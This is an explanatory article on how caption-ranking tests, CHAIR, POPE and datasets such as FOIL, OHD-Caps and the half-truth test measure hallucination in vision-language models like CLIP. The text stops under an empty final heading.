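# Measuring hallucination in vision-language models by ranking accurate descriptions against altered ones

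## What a description-ranking test measures

A description-ranking test measures hallucination in vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take images and text together. Each item consists of an image, a description that fits it (the reference caption), and one or more copies of that description with an error added (the altered captions). The model scores how well each caption matches the image, and it gets the item right if the reference caption scores highest.

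Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) give a real item of this kind in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. The reference caption for a photograph is "brown grass" and the altered caption is "blue grass". CLIP, an image-text matching model that OpenAI released in 2021, got the item wrong because it scored the altered caption higher (0.240) than the reference caption (0.236).

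A hallucination is content in a description that the image contradicts or does not support, such as the blue in "blue grass". Definitions differ slightly. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires that the content contradict the image, while the survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists nonexistent objects, attributes, behaviours and relationships. Contradictions are easier to judge than sentences about a smell or a breeze, which a photograph can neither confirm nor refute. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of about 104,000 model-written sentences that people checked against images. Its annotators marked such unverifiable sentences "unknown", and the scoring excludes them.

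An omission is true content that a description leaves out. A caption of a kitchen that doesn't mention the kettle is less complete, but it is not false. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) note in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* that captions are summaries, so they aren't expected to name every object. It is easy to overlook the difference between omission and falsehood when building a test. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, made some of their altered captions by deleting objects from the reference caption. A model that ranks one of these above the reference has favored a shorter description, which isn't necessarily false.

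Grounding is the dependence of a model's score or wording on what the image shows rather than on what text usually says. A caption can be true without being grounded. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a captioning model that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork in it. A language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" as the most likely next word, while an image model given only the picture predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The fork came from patterns in language. If the picture had contained a fork, the same patterns would have produced a true caption that was no better grounded.

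### Where the scores come from

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the version that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used in *CLIPScore*, each vector has 512 numbers. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web raised the similarity of matching pairs and lowered that of mismatched pairs. A cosine can run from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative one, and their values generally lay between about 0 and 0.4. They multiply by 2.5 to spread the scores over the range from 0 to 1, which changes no ranking. Before that multiplication, the 0.004 difference between brown and blue grass is about one percent of the usual range. Kamath and colleagues also tried "chestnut grass", which is true of the photograph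 as well, and it scored 0.249. Replacing "brown" with "chestnut" changed the score more than replacing it with "blue", which is false.

A VLM that generates text can be given a second kind of score. As it writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the image and the words so far. A tester can feed it a finished caption, read off the probability of each word, and multiply these together to get the likelihood score. But some sentences are probable whatever the image, a tendency that researchers call the language prior. Saito and colleagues measured it by pairing sentences with randomly chosen images, so that the image could contribute little. Meta's Llama 4 still gave higher likelihoods to the sentences that contained hallucinations than to the correct ones.

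The third method is to ask the VLM for a rating. Saito and colleagues gave each model an image and one sentence, and told it to rate from 0 to 100 whether the sentence describes the image correctly, giving the number before any explanation. A small program extracted the number. If the model ignored the format and the program found no number, the sentence got a 50. The main results exclude models that failed this way at least 5% of the time. The choice between likelihood and rating matters even within one model. Llama 4's likelihoods tended to be higher for the hallucinated sentences, but its ratings separated correct from incorrect sentences fairly well for several caption writers.

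### Ranking accuracy and AUROC

Ranking accuracy is the share of test items in which the reference caption scores above every altered caption. With one altered caption, an item is correct when s(c, i) > s(cₙ, i), where i is the image, c the reference caption, cₙ the altered caption and s the score. Guessing gets 50% of these items right on average.

Hessel and colleagues ran this test on FOIL, a 2017 dataset that replaces one noun phrase in a human-written caption with a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Across 32,000 images, CLIP's similarity score was higher for the original caption 87.2% of the time. Ranking by caption length was right only 50.2% of the time, so length does not distinguish the altered captions. Researchers still use this comparison to evaluate newer caption metrics. The survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) counts how often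 the original FOIL caption gets the highest score. *DISCODE* (2025), which presents a metric that gets its ratings from VLMs, reports 98.2%, which leaves little room for improvement on FOIL.

Accuracy in a two-way test can also fall well below the 50% expected from guessing. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested models on pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and the altered caption "the grass is eating the horse". The model BLIP chose the altered caption in that pair with 81% probability. Another model, FLAVA, had an accuracy of 25% over all the items about relations, which means that its scores systematically favoured the false captions.

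Adding altered captions lowers the chance level, which is 1/K when the model ranks K captions per image, including the accurate one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also test one reference caption against four scrambled versions of it, so the chance level is 20%. Liu and colleagues use 27 altered captions, which lowers it to one in 28, or 3.6%. The smaller standard CLIP model, ViT-B/32, averaged 14.3% on their test, compared with 87.2% on FOIL.

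One model can produce both figures because a one-of-K item counts as correct only when the model ranks the reference caption first. A model that ranked the reference caption second on every item would get 26 of 27 individual comparisons right each time, or 96%, but its ranking accuracy would be zero. The two tests also use different kinds of altered captions, so K alone does not explain the gap between 87.2% and 14.3%. Still, readers need both chance levels to interpret a one-of-28 result next to a two-way result.

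AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares texts across the whole test instead of within each image. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct text has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50% here too, but unlike two-way accuracy, a high AUROC requires correct texts to outscore incorrect texts from other images as well. This table shows the difference with invented scores for two imaginary models on three photographs.

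| Photograph | Model X, reference caption | Model X, altered caption | Model Y, reference caption | Model Y, altered caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 90 | 80 | 70 | 71 |
| Kitchen | 60 | 50 | 72 | 30 |
| Street | 30 | 20 | 74 | 20 |

Model X scores the reference caption higher than the altered one for all three photographs, so its two-way accuracy is 100%. AUROC compares each of the three reference captions with each of the three altered ones, and Model X scores the reference caption higher in only six of these nine comparisons (67%). For example, it gives the accurate street caption 30, which is lower than its scores for the altered beach and kitchen captions. Model Y ranks the beach captions in the wrong order, so its two-way accuracy is lower than Model X's, at 67%, but its AUROC is higher, at 89% (eight of nine comparisons).

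Model X can be used to choose the best of several captions for one image, since that only requires ranking the captions for that image correctly. Cleaning a dataset by discarding every caption below a cut-off requires scores that are comparable across images. Model X has no good cut-off for this, because any value low enough to keep the accurate street caption also keeps two false ones.

Real scores drift in this way. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 4 gave higher ratings to sentences from near the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct, even though the models received each sentence alone with no information about its position. Such drift lowers AUROC but would not affect a two-way comparison in which both captions shared it. Saito and colleagues remove one source of drift, differences in style between captioners (the models that wrote the captions), by computing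 AUROC separately for each captioner.

### Two older measures, CHAIR and POPE

There are older and more common ways to measure hallucination than ranking. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018. The model writes a caption, and a program searches it for 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large set of annotated photographs. The program maps synonyms onto the COCO names ("player" counts as a person) and has a special rule for compounds, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. It then checks the objects it finds against the image's object labels and human-written captions. CHAIRi is the number of hallucinated objects divided by all objects mentioned, and CHAIRs is the share of sentences with at least one hallucinated object. If the caption is "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" and the image has no bench,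 CHAIRi is 1/3 and CHAIRs is 1. Cases like this were the reason for a new measure, because CIDEr, an older metric that rewards overlap with human captions, scored this caption 0.87 and a rival without the bench 0.54.

CHAIR is calculated from the text a model writes, so its scores are sensitive to the length of that text. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, prompted the same models with "Generate a short caption of the image" and with "Provide a brief description of the given image". LLaVA's average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. They also distrusted CHAIR's matching rules, which researchers had written by hand for an earlier generation of captions.

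POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) replaces the caption with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Half the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, and from the objects that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. The last set, called "adversarial", targets the language prior, since a model that relies on which objects usually appear together will answer yes.

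Some models said yes to nearly everything. mPLUG-Owl, for example, answered yes to 96% of the questions in the random set and was right on 53%. A model that always says yes scores 50% on accuracy but 66.7% on F1, the combination of precision and recall that many papers report, so an F1 in the sixties can be no better than always answering yes. POPE's results also depend on how the questions are worded. When Yan and colleagues reworded the questions into negated forms with the opposite correct answers, Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, and across models the original and reworded results correlated at only 0.36. However, POPE's results correlated at 0.96 with human judgements of the same answers, and repeated runs agreed almost perfectly.

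CHAIR and POPE are both still in common use in 2026. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, evaluate their method on both. They also report recall of the objects present, because a model can lower its CHAIR score just by writing less. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found a new problem in how the yes-or-no answers are read. One method compares the model's scores for the vocabulary entries "yes" and "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced either entry in 9,000 questions, because it answers with differently encoded versions of the words. Correcting the comparison raised F1 on the adversarial questions from 76.1 to 82.2 with no change to the model. Five of the six papers they surveyed claim smaller improvements than that, and none of the six states how it read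 the answers.

### What ranking gains and gives up

Ranking by similarity or likelihood scores requires no parsing of free text, no list of 80 objects and no extraction of a yes or no, though ranking by prompted ratings does require a little parsing. The tester also knows what the error is and where it appears. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, changes "sofa" to "chair" in "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room", so a wrong ranking points to one word. The error can also be a colour or a relation. A model's general tendency to approve doesn't affect the ranking, because it raises both scores equally. Ranking also works on dual encoders such as CLIP, which don't write captions or answer questions but serve as the visual component in many VLMs that do. Liu and colleagues built their 28-way test for that reason.

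A ranking test does not examine the text a model writes itself. Someone else chooses the errors in the altered captions, so a model that scores "blue grass" too high might never write it, and the errors it does write may not be in the test. Ranking accuracy is also not a hallucination rate, so CLIP's 14.3% does not mean that 86% of what it produces is false. And because the text is fixed in advance, a model cannot avoid errors by saying less, as it can when it writes its own captions. In Li and colleagues' CHAIR results, InstructBLIP had a hallucinated object in under 4% of its captions, the lowest figure among the five models they prompted, and its captions averaged about eight words.

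## How accurate captions are turned into false ones

There are three basic ways to edit an accurate caption: replace part of it, insert something, or delete something. The table shows each edit on a caption from the 28-way test of Liu and colleagues. The insertion and deletion are also theirs, but the replacement is invented.

| Edit | Caption | True of the photograph? | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
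| None | A person on a snowboard weaves down a mountain slope. | Yes | 10 |
| Replacement | A person on a sled weaves down a mountain slope. | No | 10 |
| Insertion | A person with a backpack on a snowboard weaves down a mountain slope. | No | 13 |
| Deletion | A snowboard glides down the mountain slope. | Yes, but less complete | 7 |

A caption can be read as several claims joined by "and", such as "there is a person", "there is a snowboard" and "the person is on the snowboard". It is true only if every claim is true, so replacing a true claim with a false one, or adding a false claim, makes it false. Removing a claim from an accurate caption normally leaves it true. If A, B and C are all true, then "A and C" is also true, though less complete.

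Replacement keeps the caption about the same length, so a model can't succeed just by scoring shorter or longer captions higher. But it removes the snowboard as well as adding the sled, so a model might score the reference caption higher because "snowboard" matches the photograph, and not because there is no sled. Insertion avoids this problem by keeping every true claim, but it always makes the altered caption longer, so a model that scored shorter text higher would get every item right. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, use only insertions and control for length by also adding a true detail of the same kind, which should raise the score.

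Deletion is different because it usually leaves the caption true. The photograph does show a snowboard going down a slope, so ranking this caption against the reference compares two true descriptions. This measures sensitivity to omission, not hallucination.

This affects how to read scores on Liu and colleagues' test, where 21 of the 27 altered captions come from insertion and six from deletion. If all six deletions were true, a model that rejected every false caption but did not penalize missing detail would be guessing among seven true captions, including the reference. It would rank the reference first one time in seven, or 14.3%, which happens to be the smaller CLIP model's average. CLIP is not such a model, since Kargi and colleagues found that it often prefers a caption with a false addition, but we could not distinguish the two by ranking accuracy alone.

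The rule about deletion has exceptions when the deleted word limits or reverses the meaning of its neighbours. Removing "no" from "a street with no cars" makes the caption false, as does removing "toy" from "a toy elephant on a shelf" or "almost" from "an almost empty glass". Replacement and insertion also have exceptions. Replacing "dog" with "animal" leaves a true caption true, as does inserting "possibly" before a doubtful detail. The operation that produced a caption therefore doesn't determine whether the caption is false.

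The operations also overlap in practice. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to edit the captions. When they asked it to add a car to the snowboard caption, it wrote "A person in a car weaves down a mountain slope", which replaces the snowboard. For deletions, they asked GPT-4 to remove the object "to make the semantics of the sentence different", but a caption can change meaning without becoming false.

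### FOIL, nocaps-FOIL and HAT

FOIL uses only replacement. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, started from COCO, whose object categories fall into 11 broader groups such as animals and vehicles. They paired words from the same group, so that "bicycle" could become "motorcycle" or "car", and "bird" could become "dog". They left out categories with names longer than one word, which left 73 categories and 472 pairs. They used some pairs in the training data and the others in the test data, so that a model could not just learn which replacements to expect.

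A noun could be replaced only if more than one of the image's human-written captions mentioned it, which suggests that the object is easy to see. The new word had to name an object missing from COCO's labels for that image. This process produced about 3.3 million altered captions. The final dataset keeps those to which Neuraltalk, a 2015 captioning model trained on COCO's original captions, assigned the highest probability. It has 297,268 pairs of original and altered captions for 97,847 images.

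These were the hardest errors by the standard of a 2015 model, which may partly explain why recent caption metrics do well on FOIL. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) evaluates its metric on both FOIL and its video counterpart, ActivityNet-FOIL.

Because every wrong word in FOIL is the name of a COCO category, the dataset favours metrics that look for those categories. In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps CHAIR, which searches captions for COCO objects. They found that CHAIR identified the wrong object in 79% of FOIL's altered captions, but only 14% of those in nocaps-FOIL, a dataset they built with a wider range of objects.

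The images in nocaps-FOIL come from nocaps, a captioning dataset with many kinds of object that COCO lacks. For each image, Petryk and colleagues took one human-written caption and looked for words that matched any of 600 object classes or a close relative. They picked one at random and replaced it with a related class. There were too many classes to choose replacements by hand, so they compared the classes using embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. The nearest class was often a synonym, which would have left the caption true. They therefore used the tenth-nearest class, which was usually still related but looked different. A grammar checker then removed ungrammatical results, leaving 2,500 caption pairs. Unlike FOIL's procedure, theirs does not check that the new object is absent from the image.

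Petryk and colleagues also released HAT, a set of 490 unaltered captions generated by four captioning models. Trained annotators marked every word that the image did not support, after an earlier attempt with crowd workers gave poor results. HAT therefore contains natural errors, which the models made unprompted, while FOIL and nocaps-FOIL contain injected errors, which were added to captions on purpose. The natural errors include wrong verbs, numbers and relations as well as wrong objects.

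HAT does not pair each faulty caption with an accurate version of the same text, so it can't support the paired comparison that FOIL allows. It can still show whether a metric gives lower scores to captions with errors across the whole set. HalDec-Bench excludes doubtful cases, but HAT instructed its annotators to mark a word even when they couldn't tell whether the image supported it, such as "smiling" for a child seen only from behind.

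### Choosing the false content

Test designers also have to choose which wrong object to use. Liu and colleagues select the objects they insert in the same three ways as POPE: at random, by frequency, and by co-occurrence with the objects in the image.

Suppose a photograph shows a plate of food on a table, and the caption is made false by adding an object that isn't there. Choosing the object at random might add a giraffe, choosing by frequency might add a person, and choosing by co-occurrence might add a fork. Giraffes rarely appear in descriptions of meals, so a language model could reject that caption without the photograph, and success on it is weak evidence of grounding. With the fork, the language prior favours the false caption, so a model needs information from the image to reject it. The person is an intermediate case, plausible in almost any photograph but not especially likely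 in this one.

Results on FOIL fit this account. Shekhar and colleagues trained two models to classify captions as correct or wrong. Both failed more often when the wrong word was close in meaning to the original, and when either word was common in the dataset's captions. But these factors do not explain all the results. Both models caught every case in which "glove" had replaced "racket" and none in which "airplane" had replaced "motorcycle", although the second error would be obvious to a person.

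*HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) tested the effect of co-occurrence with yes-or-no questions about attributes, relations and scenes. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, and the other half described false combinations that language or images make likely. When the bias came from language, VLMs answered only 35% of the scene questions correctly, because they said yes to 81% of them. They answered 71% of the relation questions correctly, so a likely combination does not always mislead a model.

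*H-POPE* (2024) makes some false attributes hard to detect by taking them from a different object in the same image. If a picture shows a lemon and an eggplant, for example, the false caption could mention a purple lemon. Both "purple" and "lemon" match something in the picture, so a model will miss the error if it only checks each word separately and doesn't connect the colour with the right object.

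### Editing with language models

Replacing words by rule can go wrong when a word has more than one meaning. FOIL's procedure replaced "orange" with "banana" in a caption where orange was a colour, which produced "Blue and banana large birds on tree with metal pot". Every annotator who saw this caption accepted it as correct. Language models can use context, and they can also change attributes and relations, which are harder to edit by rule than single nouns.

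Park and colleagues built HalLoc by combining questions about images with false answers. They took the questions from GQA, a dataset that also lists the objects in each image with their attributes and relations. Some false answers come from the patterns described above. Others are mistakes that two VLMs made when answering the questions, kept only if three other VLMs all rejected them. GPT-4 later writes these natural errors into a different text.

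To place an error in an accurate text, GPT-4 looks in the text for the answer to the question. Suppose the question is what a shelf is made of and the false answer is "glass". If the text mentions a wooden shelf, GPT-4 replaces "wooden" with "glass". If the text doesn't give the material, GPT-4 adds a phrase containing the false answer in a suitable place.

Park and colleagues also try to prevent false answers from being accidentally true. For questions about attributes, they give GPT-4 a list of the object's other true attributes. If a shelf is both wooden and brown, for example, changing "wooden" to "brown" would not create an error. GPT-4 also removes synonyms of the correct answer and absurd combinations such as a "delicious car". It checks the result after each edit and has up to three attempts.

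Even so, many edits failed. In HalLoc's longer captions, 57% of object edits and 61% of scene edits succeeded, but only 33% of attribute edits and 30% of relation edits did. Failed edits do not enter the dataset, so errors that are easy for GPT-4 to write are overrepresented. The longer captions have 24,037 errors about objects and 9,192 about relations, an imbalance that Park and colleagues attribute to the failures.

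HalLoc has 155,953 samples, but only 39,237 are captions in the usual sense, averaging 58 words. The others are mostly one-word answers and single sentences. Park and colleagues made the dataset to train models that mark individual false words, but an original text and its edited version can also serve as the reference caption and altered caption in a ranking test. Human evaluators examined 100 samples from each of the dataset's three parts and judged the supposedly false words to be false in 91% of cases.

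In a longer caption, one error may depend on another. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues) gives the example of a model that mentions apples when the image has none, then describes where they are in relation to other objects. If an editor corrects only the first mention, the hallucination remains and the text becomes incoherent, because it refers back to apples it no longer introduces.

Wada and colleagues deal with this by recording how the errors depend on each other. They start with descriptions that VLMs wrote and that human annotators judged to be free of hallucination. The language model o3-mini then inserts six types of errors and lists the connections between them. It checks these connections in a second pass, because the first pass often linked errors to text that did not exist.

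A program turns the list into a graph, with each error as a point and arrows from it to the errors that depend on it. The program first removes any loops, so that no error depends on itself. It then picks errors at random and removes each one along with everything that depends on it. Removing the apples also removes the false statement about their position, but the program can remove that statement alone and leave the apples in the description. One original description can therefore produce several consistent versions with different errors. The full dataset has about 20,000 of these synthetic samples.

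Their purpose is to train a model that finds and corrects errors, so a sample can contain many errors. In one example, a blue display stand becomes red, five backpacks become four, and Cyrillic writing becomes Thai. A ranking test with this description would show whether the errors together lowered its score, but not which ones the model had detected. To find that out, it would be better to keep only one error and any others that depend on it.

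### What makes a test item valid

A ranking item tests for hallucination only if the reference caption is true and the altered caption is false. The two should also differ in only one respect and read equally naturally, or the result will have other explanations. Published datasets have violated each of these conditions.

Reference captions are not always true, even when people wrote them. Shekhar and colleagues asked 738 English speakers to judge 984 of FOIL's captions, with three judgements for each. The majority was right about 94.5% of the altered captions but only 91.2% of the originals. Some originals had spelling mistakes, such as "drown" for "brown". When all three people rejected an original caption, the caption was nearly always wrong; one, for example, used "motorcycle" for a bicycle. A model can lose a point for correctly giving such a caption a low score.

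Altered captions can be true by accident. FOIL's procedure changed "laptop" to "keyboard" in a caption about a cat on a bed, and all the annotators accepted the result, presumably because an open laptop has a keyboard. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 added "under the sky" to a caption about a barber working at the side of a street, a detail that is probably true. This risk is greatest for the most useful errors, because an object that often appears in similar scenes makes a difficult test but is also more likely to be in the picture unlabelled.

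The risk that an altered caption is still true also grows when the editor can't see the image. Kargi and colleagues had a language model write phrases that were meant to be false, using only the caption text. A VLM then checked 1,000 of the phrases intended for training and flagged 24.6% as true. This is a rough estimate, because the VLM agreed with human judgements on 80% of phrases about objects and only 56% of those about relations. If about a quarter of the altered captions in a two-way test were true, a perfect judge of truth would have to guess on those items and would score about 88% on average. For their own test, Kargi and colleagues checked all 1,437 comparisons by hand and discarded any altered caption that was true or ambiguous.

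An altered caption should differ from the accurate one in only one thing, so that the test stays difficult and its results are easy to interpret. Shekhar and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset that paired "two elephants standing next to each other in a grass field" with "a herd of giraffes standing next to each other in a dirt field". A model can reject the second caption by noticing either the animals or the ground. In a more extreme case, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to remove "food" from a caption that described energy drinks and a Starbucks cup but did not contain the word. Their procedure lets GPT-4 change other details in such cases, and it returned a caption about green tea, herbal tea bags and a porcelain cup. Some errors require changing more than one word, as with the apples and their position, but every change should then follow from the same false claim.

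Naturalness is harder to check, because an altered caption can be fluent and still be less natural than the reference. The grammar checker for nocaps-FOIL removes only ungrammatical captions. HalLoc's evaluators judged that 98% of the edits fitted their context, but did not compare the edited text with the original. A more direct check is a text-only baseline, which tries to pick the accurate caption without the image. If it does better than chance, some of the answers can be guessed from the wording alone.

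## Tests that score by image-text similarity

A dual encoder such as CLIP scores each caption by the similarity between the caption's vector and the image's vector. CLIP scores the accurate caption higher in almost nine pairs out of ten on one ranking test, but in about one out of three on another. Much of this gap comes from differences in how the tests alter captions.

### OHD-Caps

Liu and colleagues made their 28-way test, OHD-Caps (OHD stands for Object Hallucination Detection), to find out whether the hallucinations of VLMs could start in CLIP. The test set has 1,500 images, with 500 each from COCO, Flickr30K (another collection of photographs with human-written captions) and the part of nocaps whose objects are not in COCO.

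For each image, a segmentation model called SEEM first lists the objects present. Liu and colleagues then choose nine absent objects: three at random, three by frequency and three by co-occurrence. GPT-4 inserts one, two or all three objects of each kind into the caption. This gives seven altered captions per kind (three with one added object, three with two and one with all three), or 21 across the three kinds. Another six captions come from removing one or two of three objects that SEEM found, and these may still be true.

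This table gives the percentage of items in which selected models ranked the reference caption first. Guessing would give 3.6%.

| Model | COCO | Flickr30K | nocaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| CoCa | 26.0 | 24.4 | 20.0 | 23.5 |
| XVLM, 4 million training images | 46.4 | 35.8 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| SigLIP, largest version | 50.8 | 41.4 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
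| BLIP, 14 million training images | 51.4 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 47.1 |
| BLIP2 | 62.6 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 48.7 |

The VLM LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP ViT-L/14, the larger of the two standard models here, that takes higher-resolution images. This version averages 23.3%. SigLIP is also a dual encoder, but it was trained to judge each image-caption pair separately. It has the best average among the dual encoders that had no special training on altered captions. BLIP and BLIP2 do better still, but Liu and colleagues scored them using a part of each model that processes the image and text together and estimates whether they match, rather than using cosine similarity. BLIP2's lead over SigLIP may therefore come from the scoring method as well as from what the model learned.

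Liu and colleagues observe that larger models generally do better, but there are exceptions. CoCa, with 2.1 billion parameters, scores 23.5%, while XVLM, with 216 million, scores 38.7%. More training data doesn't always help either. A version of XVLM trained on 16 million images instead of 4 million averages only 27.7%, and BLIP falls from 47.1% to 36.7% when its training set grows from 14 million images to 129 million.

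Liu and colleagues attribute CLIP's low score to its training, in which the mismatched captions belong to other images in the same batch. A caption about a kitchen is easy to reject for a photograph of a beach, so CLIP can succeed without learning the details of either picture. CLIP's web captions are also often short and inaccurate. Poor captions would explain the drop in XVLM's and BLIP's scores if their extra training data was of lower quality, though Liu and colleagues did not test that.

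### Converting a 28-way score into two-way accuracy

Because one lost comparison is enough to fail an item, CLIP ViT-L/14's 19% doesn't mean that it prefers a false caption to a true one 81% of the time. In 81% of the items it loses at least one of the 27 comparisons, but the score doesn't show how many. If it loses all 27 each time, its average two-way accuracy is 19%. If it loses exactly one each time, the average is

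0.19 + 0.81 × 26/27 ≈ 0.97,

or 97%. The same calculation for BLIP2 gives a range from 49% to 98%. The two ranges overlap so much that BLIP2 could even have the lower two-way accuracy of the two.

The 27 comparisons also depend on each other. Suppose the three frequent objects for an image are a car, a chair and a dog. The car appears in four of the seven captions made from them, once alone, twice in a pair and once with both other objects. If mentioning a car raises the similarity for this image, CLIP may get several comparisons wrong for that single reason. One such object out of nine is enough to fail the item. OHD-Caps therefore measures how often the reference caption scores higher than all 27 related alternatives, which is much harder than scoring higher than a typical one.

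The score alone also doesn't show which captions CLIP ranks higher. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, report that it tends to rank captions with extra objects higher. For one photograph, CLIP gave the accurate caption, "A lady and two children in the street playing with a tennis racquet", a lower score than a version that added a car and a chair.

### The half-truth test

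Kargi and colleagues study such additions by comparing a short true description with a half-truth, their term for the same description plus one false detail. If a photograph shows a dog that is not on a skateboard, for example, "a dog" should score higher than "a dog on a skateboard".

The short descriptions come from longer captions. A language model splits each caption into entities, such as "a brown horse", and relations, such as "horse near barn", then writes a false version of each by changing one element. The short description is one of the entities, and the half-truth adds "and" followed by a false version of another entity or a relation from the same caption. For example, "a barn" could become "a barn and a white horse" (a false entity) or "a barn and a brown horse inside a barn" (a false relation).

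Of the 1,437 comparisons, 757 add an entity and 680 add a relation. They come from three sources. Two use COCO captions, with false details from the language models Qwen and Mistral, and the third uses captions from CC3M, a collection of web images, with false details from Qwen. The table shows how often the smaller standard CLIP model, ViT-B/32, scored the true description higher, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

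| Source | All | False entity added | False relation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Qwen | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| COCO, Mistral | 28.6% | 34.5% | 21.3% |
| CC3M, Qwen | 36.1% | 46.6% | 24.2% |

CLIP preferred the half-truth in about two thirds of the comparisons. The result for false relations is well below 50% in all three sources. The result for false entities is less consistent. On CC3M it is 46.6%, but that comes from only 251 comparisons, too few to distinguish it from guessing.

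### Why a false detail can raise similarity

Kargi and colleagues argue that CLIP's training aligns images with whole captions and gives little direct feedback about the parts. A caption that names the right kind of scene is usually the correct match, so CLIP can often find the match without checking every claim. Similarity therefore depends heavily on broad overlap in content. A plausible extra detail can increase this overlap, and the training does not specifically teach CLIP to lower the score when that detail is false.

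False relations can also raise the score because the added phrase usually names a second object from the original caption, which is therefore in the picture. In "a barn and a brown horse inside a barn", the brown horse is there and only "inside" is wrong. The half-truth adds both a true claim and a false one to the short description, so its score goes up if CLIP responds to the horse more than to its position.

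In the first COCO set, 59 of the 254 entity comparisons change an attribute instead of an object, as when the brown horse becomes white. In these too, the half-truth mentions an object that the short description leaves out, so its score combines any gain from naming more of the picture with the penalty for the error. Scoring the half-truth higher is still a mistake, since the longer description is false, but it doesn't show that CLIP represents the horse as being inside the barn.

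Kargi and colleagues compare this pattern to the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People sometimes judge a detailed statement more likely than a shorter statement it contains, although adding a condition can't make a statement more likely. This similarity in outcome doesn't imply that CLIP and people make the error for the same reason.

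### Adding a true detail as a third option

To rule out a mere preference for short text, Kargi and colleagues add a third description, which extends the short one with a true detail of the same kind. An item then counts as correct only if

s(true addition) > s(short description) > s(false addition),

where s is the similarity to the image. For the barn, "a barn and a brown horse" should come first, "a barn" second and "a barn and a white horse" third. A preference for short text breaks the first inequality and a preference for long text breaks the second. Three descriptions can appear in six orders, so a random ranking would be right 16.7% of the time.

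CLIP ordered the three descriptions correctly in 18.9% of the items in the first COCO set, which is close to random. It scored 26.0% for entities and 11.8% for relations.

Both results come from the same items, so they can be combined. CLIP scored the short description above the false addition in 34.0% of items, and in 18.9% it also scored the true addition highest. In the other 15.1%, the true addition did not score above the short description either. So for about 44% of the items CLIP got right on the half-truth test, its success might reflect a lower score for any addition.

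The three-way requirement is also strict because a model that raised its score slightly for false details and strongly for true ones would fail every item, even though it would always score the true addition higher than the false one.

### Specificity rates

*SPECS* (2025) introduces two rates that keep the responses to true and false details separate. The first is the share of cases in which adding a true detail raises the similarity. The second is the share in which adding a false detail lowers it. (The printed formula for the second rate has its inequality the wrong way round, but the definition in words is clear, and the results fit it.)

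The measurements use 7,805 images with ten captions each. A program cuts every caption into phrases that add visual information, then rebuilds the caption by adding the phrases from left to right. A description of a cat under a blanket, for example, could gain the phrase "with fringed edges". To create a false addition, the program appends a phrase from the caption of another randomly chosen image.

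The table gives results for three models without the training that the paper proposes. LongCLIP is a version of CLIP that can read longer texts.

| Model | True detail raises similarity | False detail lowers similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.6% | 68.3% |
| LongCLIP | 60.1% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP | 58.6% | 76.3% |

Guessing would give 50% for both rates, so all three models change their scores in the right direction more than half the time. But they are far from reliable, and CLIP fails to raise its score for more than a third of the true details.

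Each rate is also hard to interpret without the other. SigLIP lowers its score for more false details than CLIP does, but it raises its score for fewer true ones, so part of its advantage could be a general tendency to score longer text lower. To allow for this, we can compare how often each kind of addition raises the score. Ignoring ties, CLIP's score rises for 62.6% of true details and 31.7% of false ones, a difference of 31 percentage points. SigLIP's rises for 58.6% and 23.7%, a difference of 35 points, so it is only slightly better by this measure.

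CLIP's second rate was 68.3%, but in the half-truth test it penalized only 34.0% of false details in the first COCO set. The gap may arise because the two tests use very different false details. A phrase from a random caption might add an airport to a description of a cat, and the paper calls these negatives easy. The half-truths usually fit the scene and often mention objects that are in the image.

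### Newer metrics on FOIL and nocaps-FOIL

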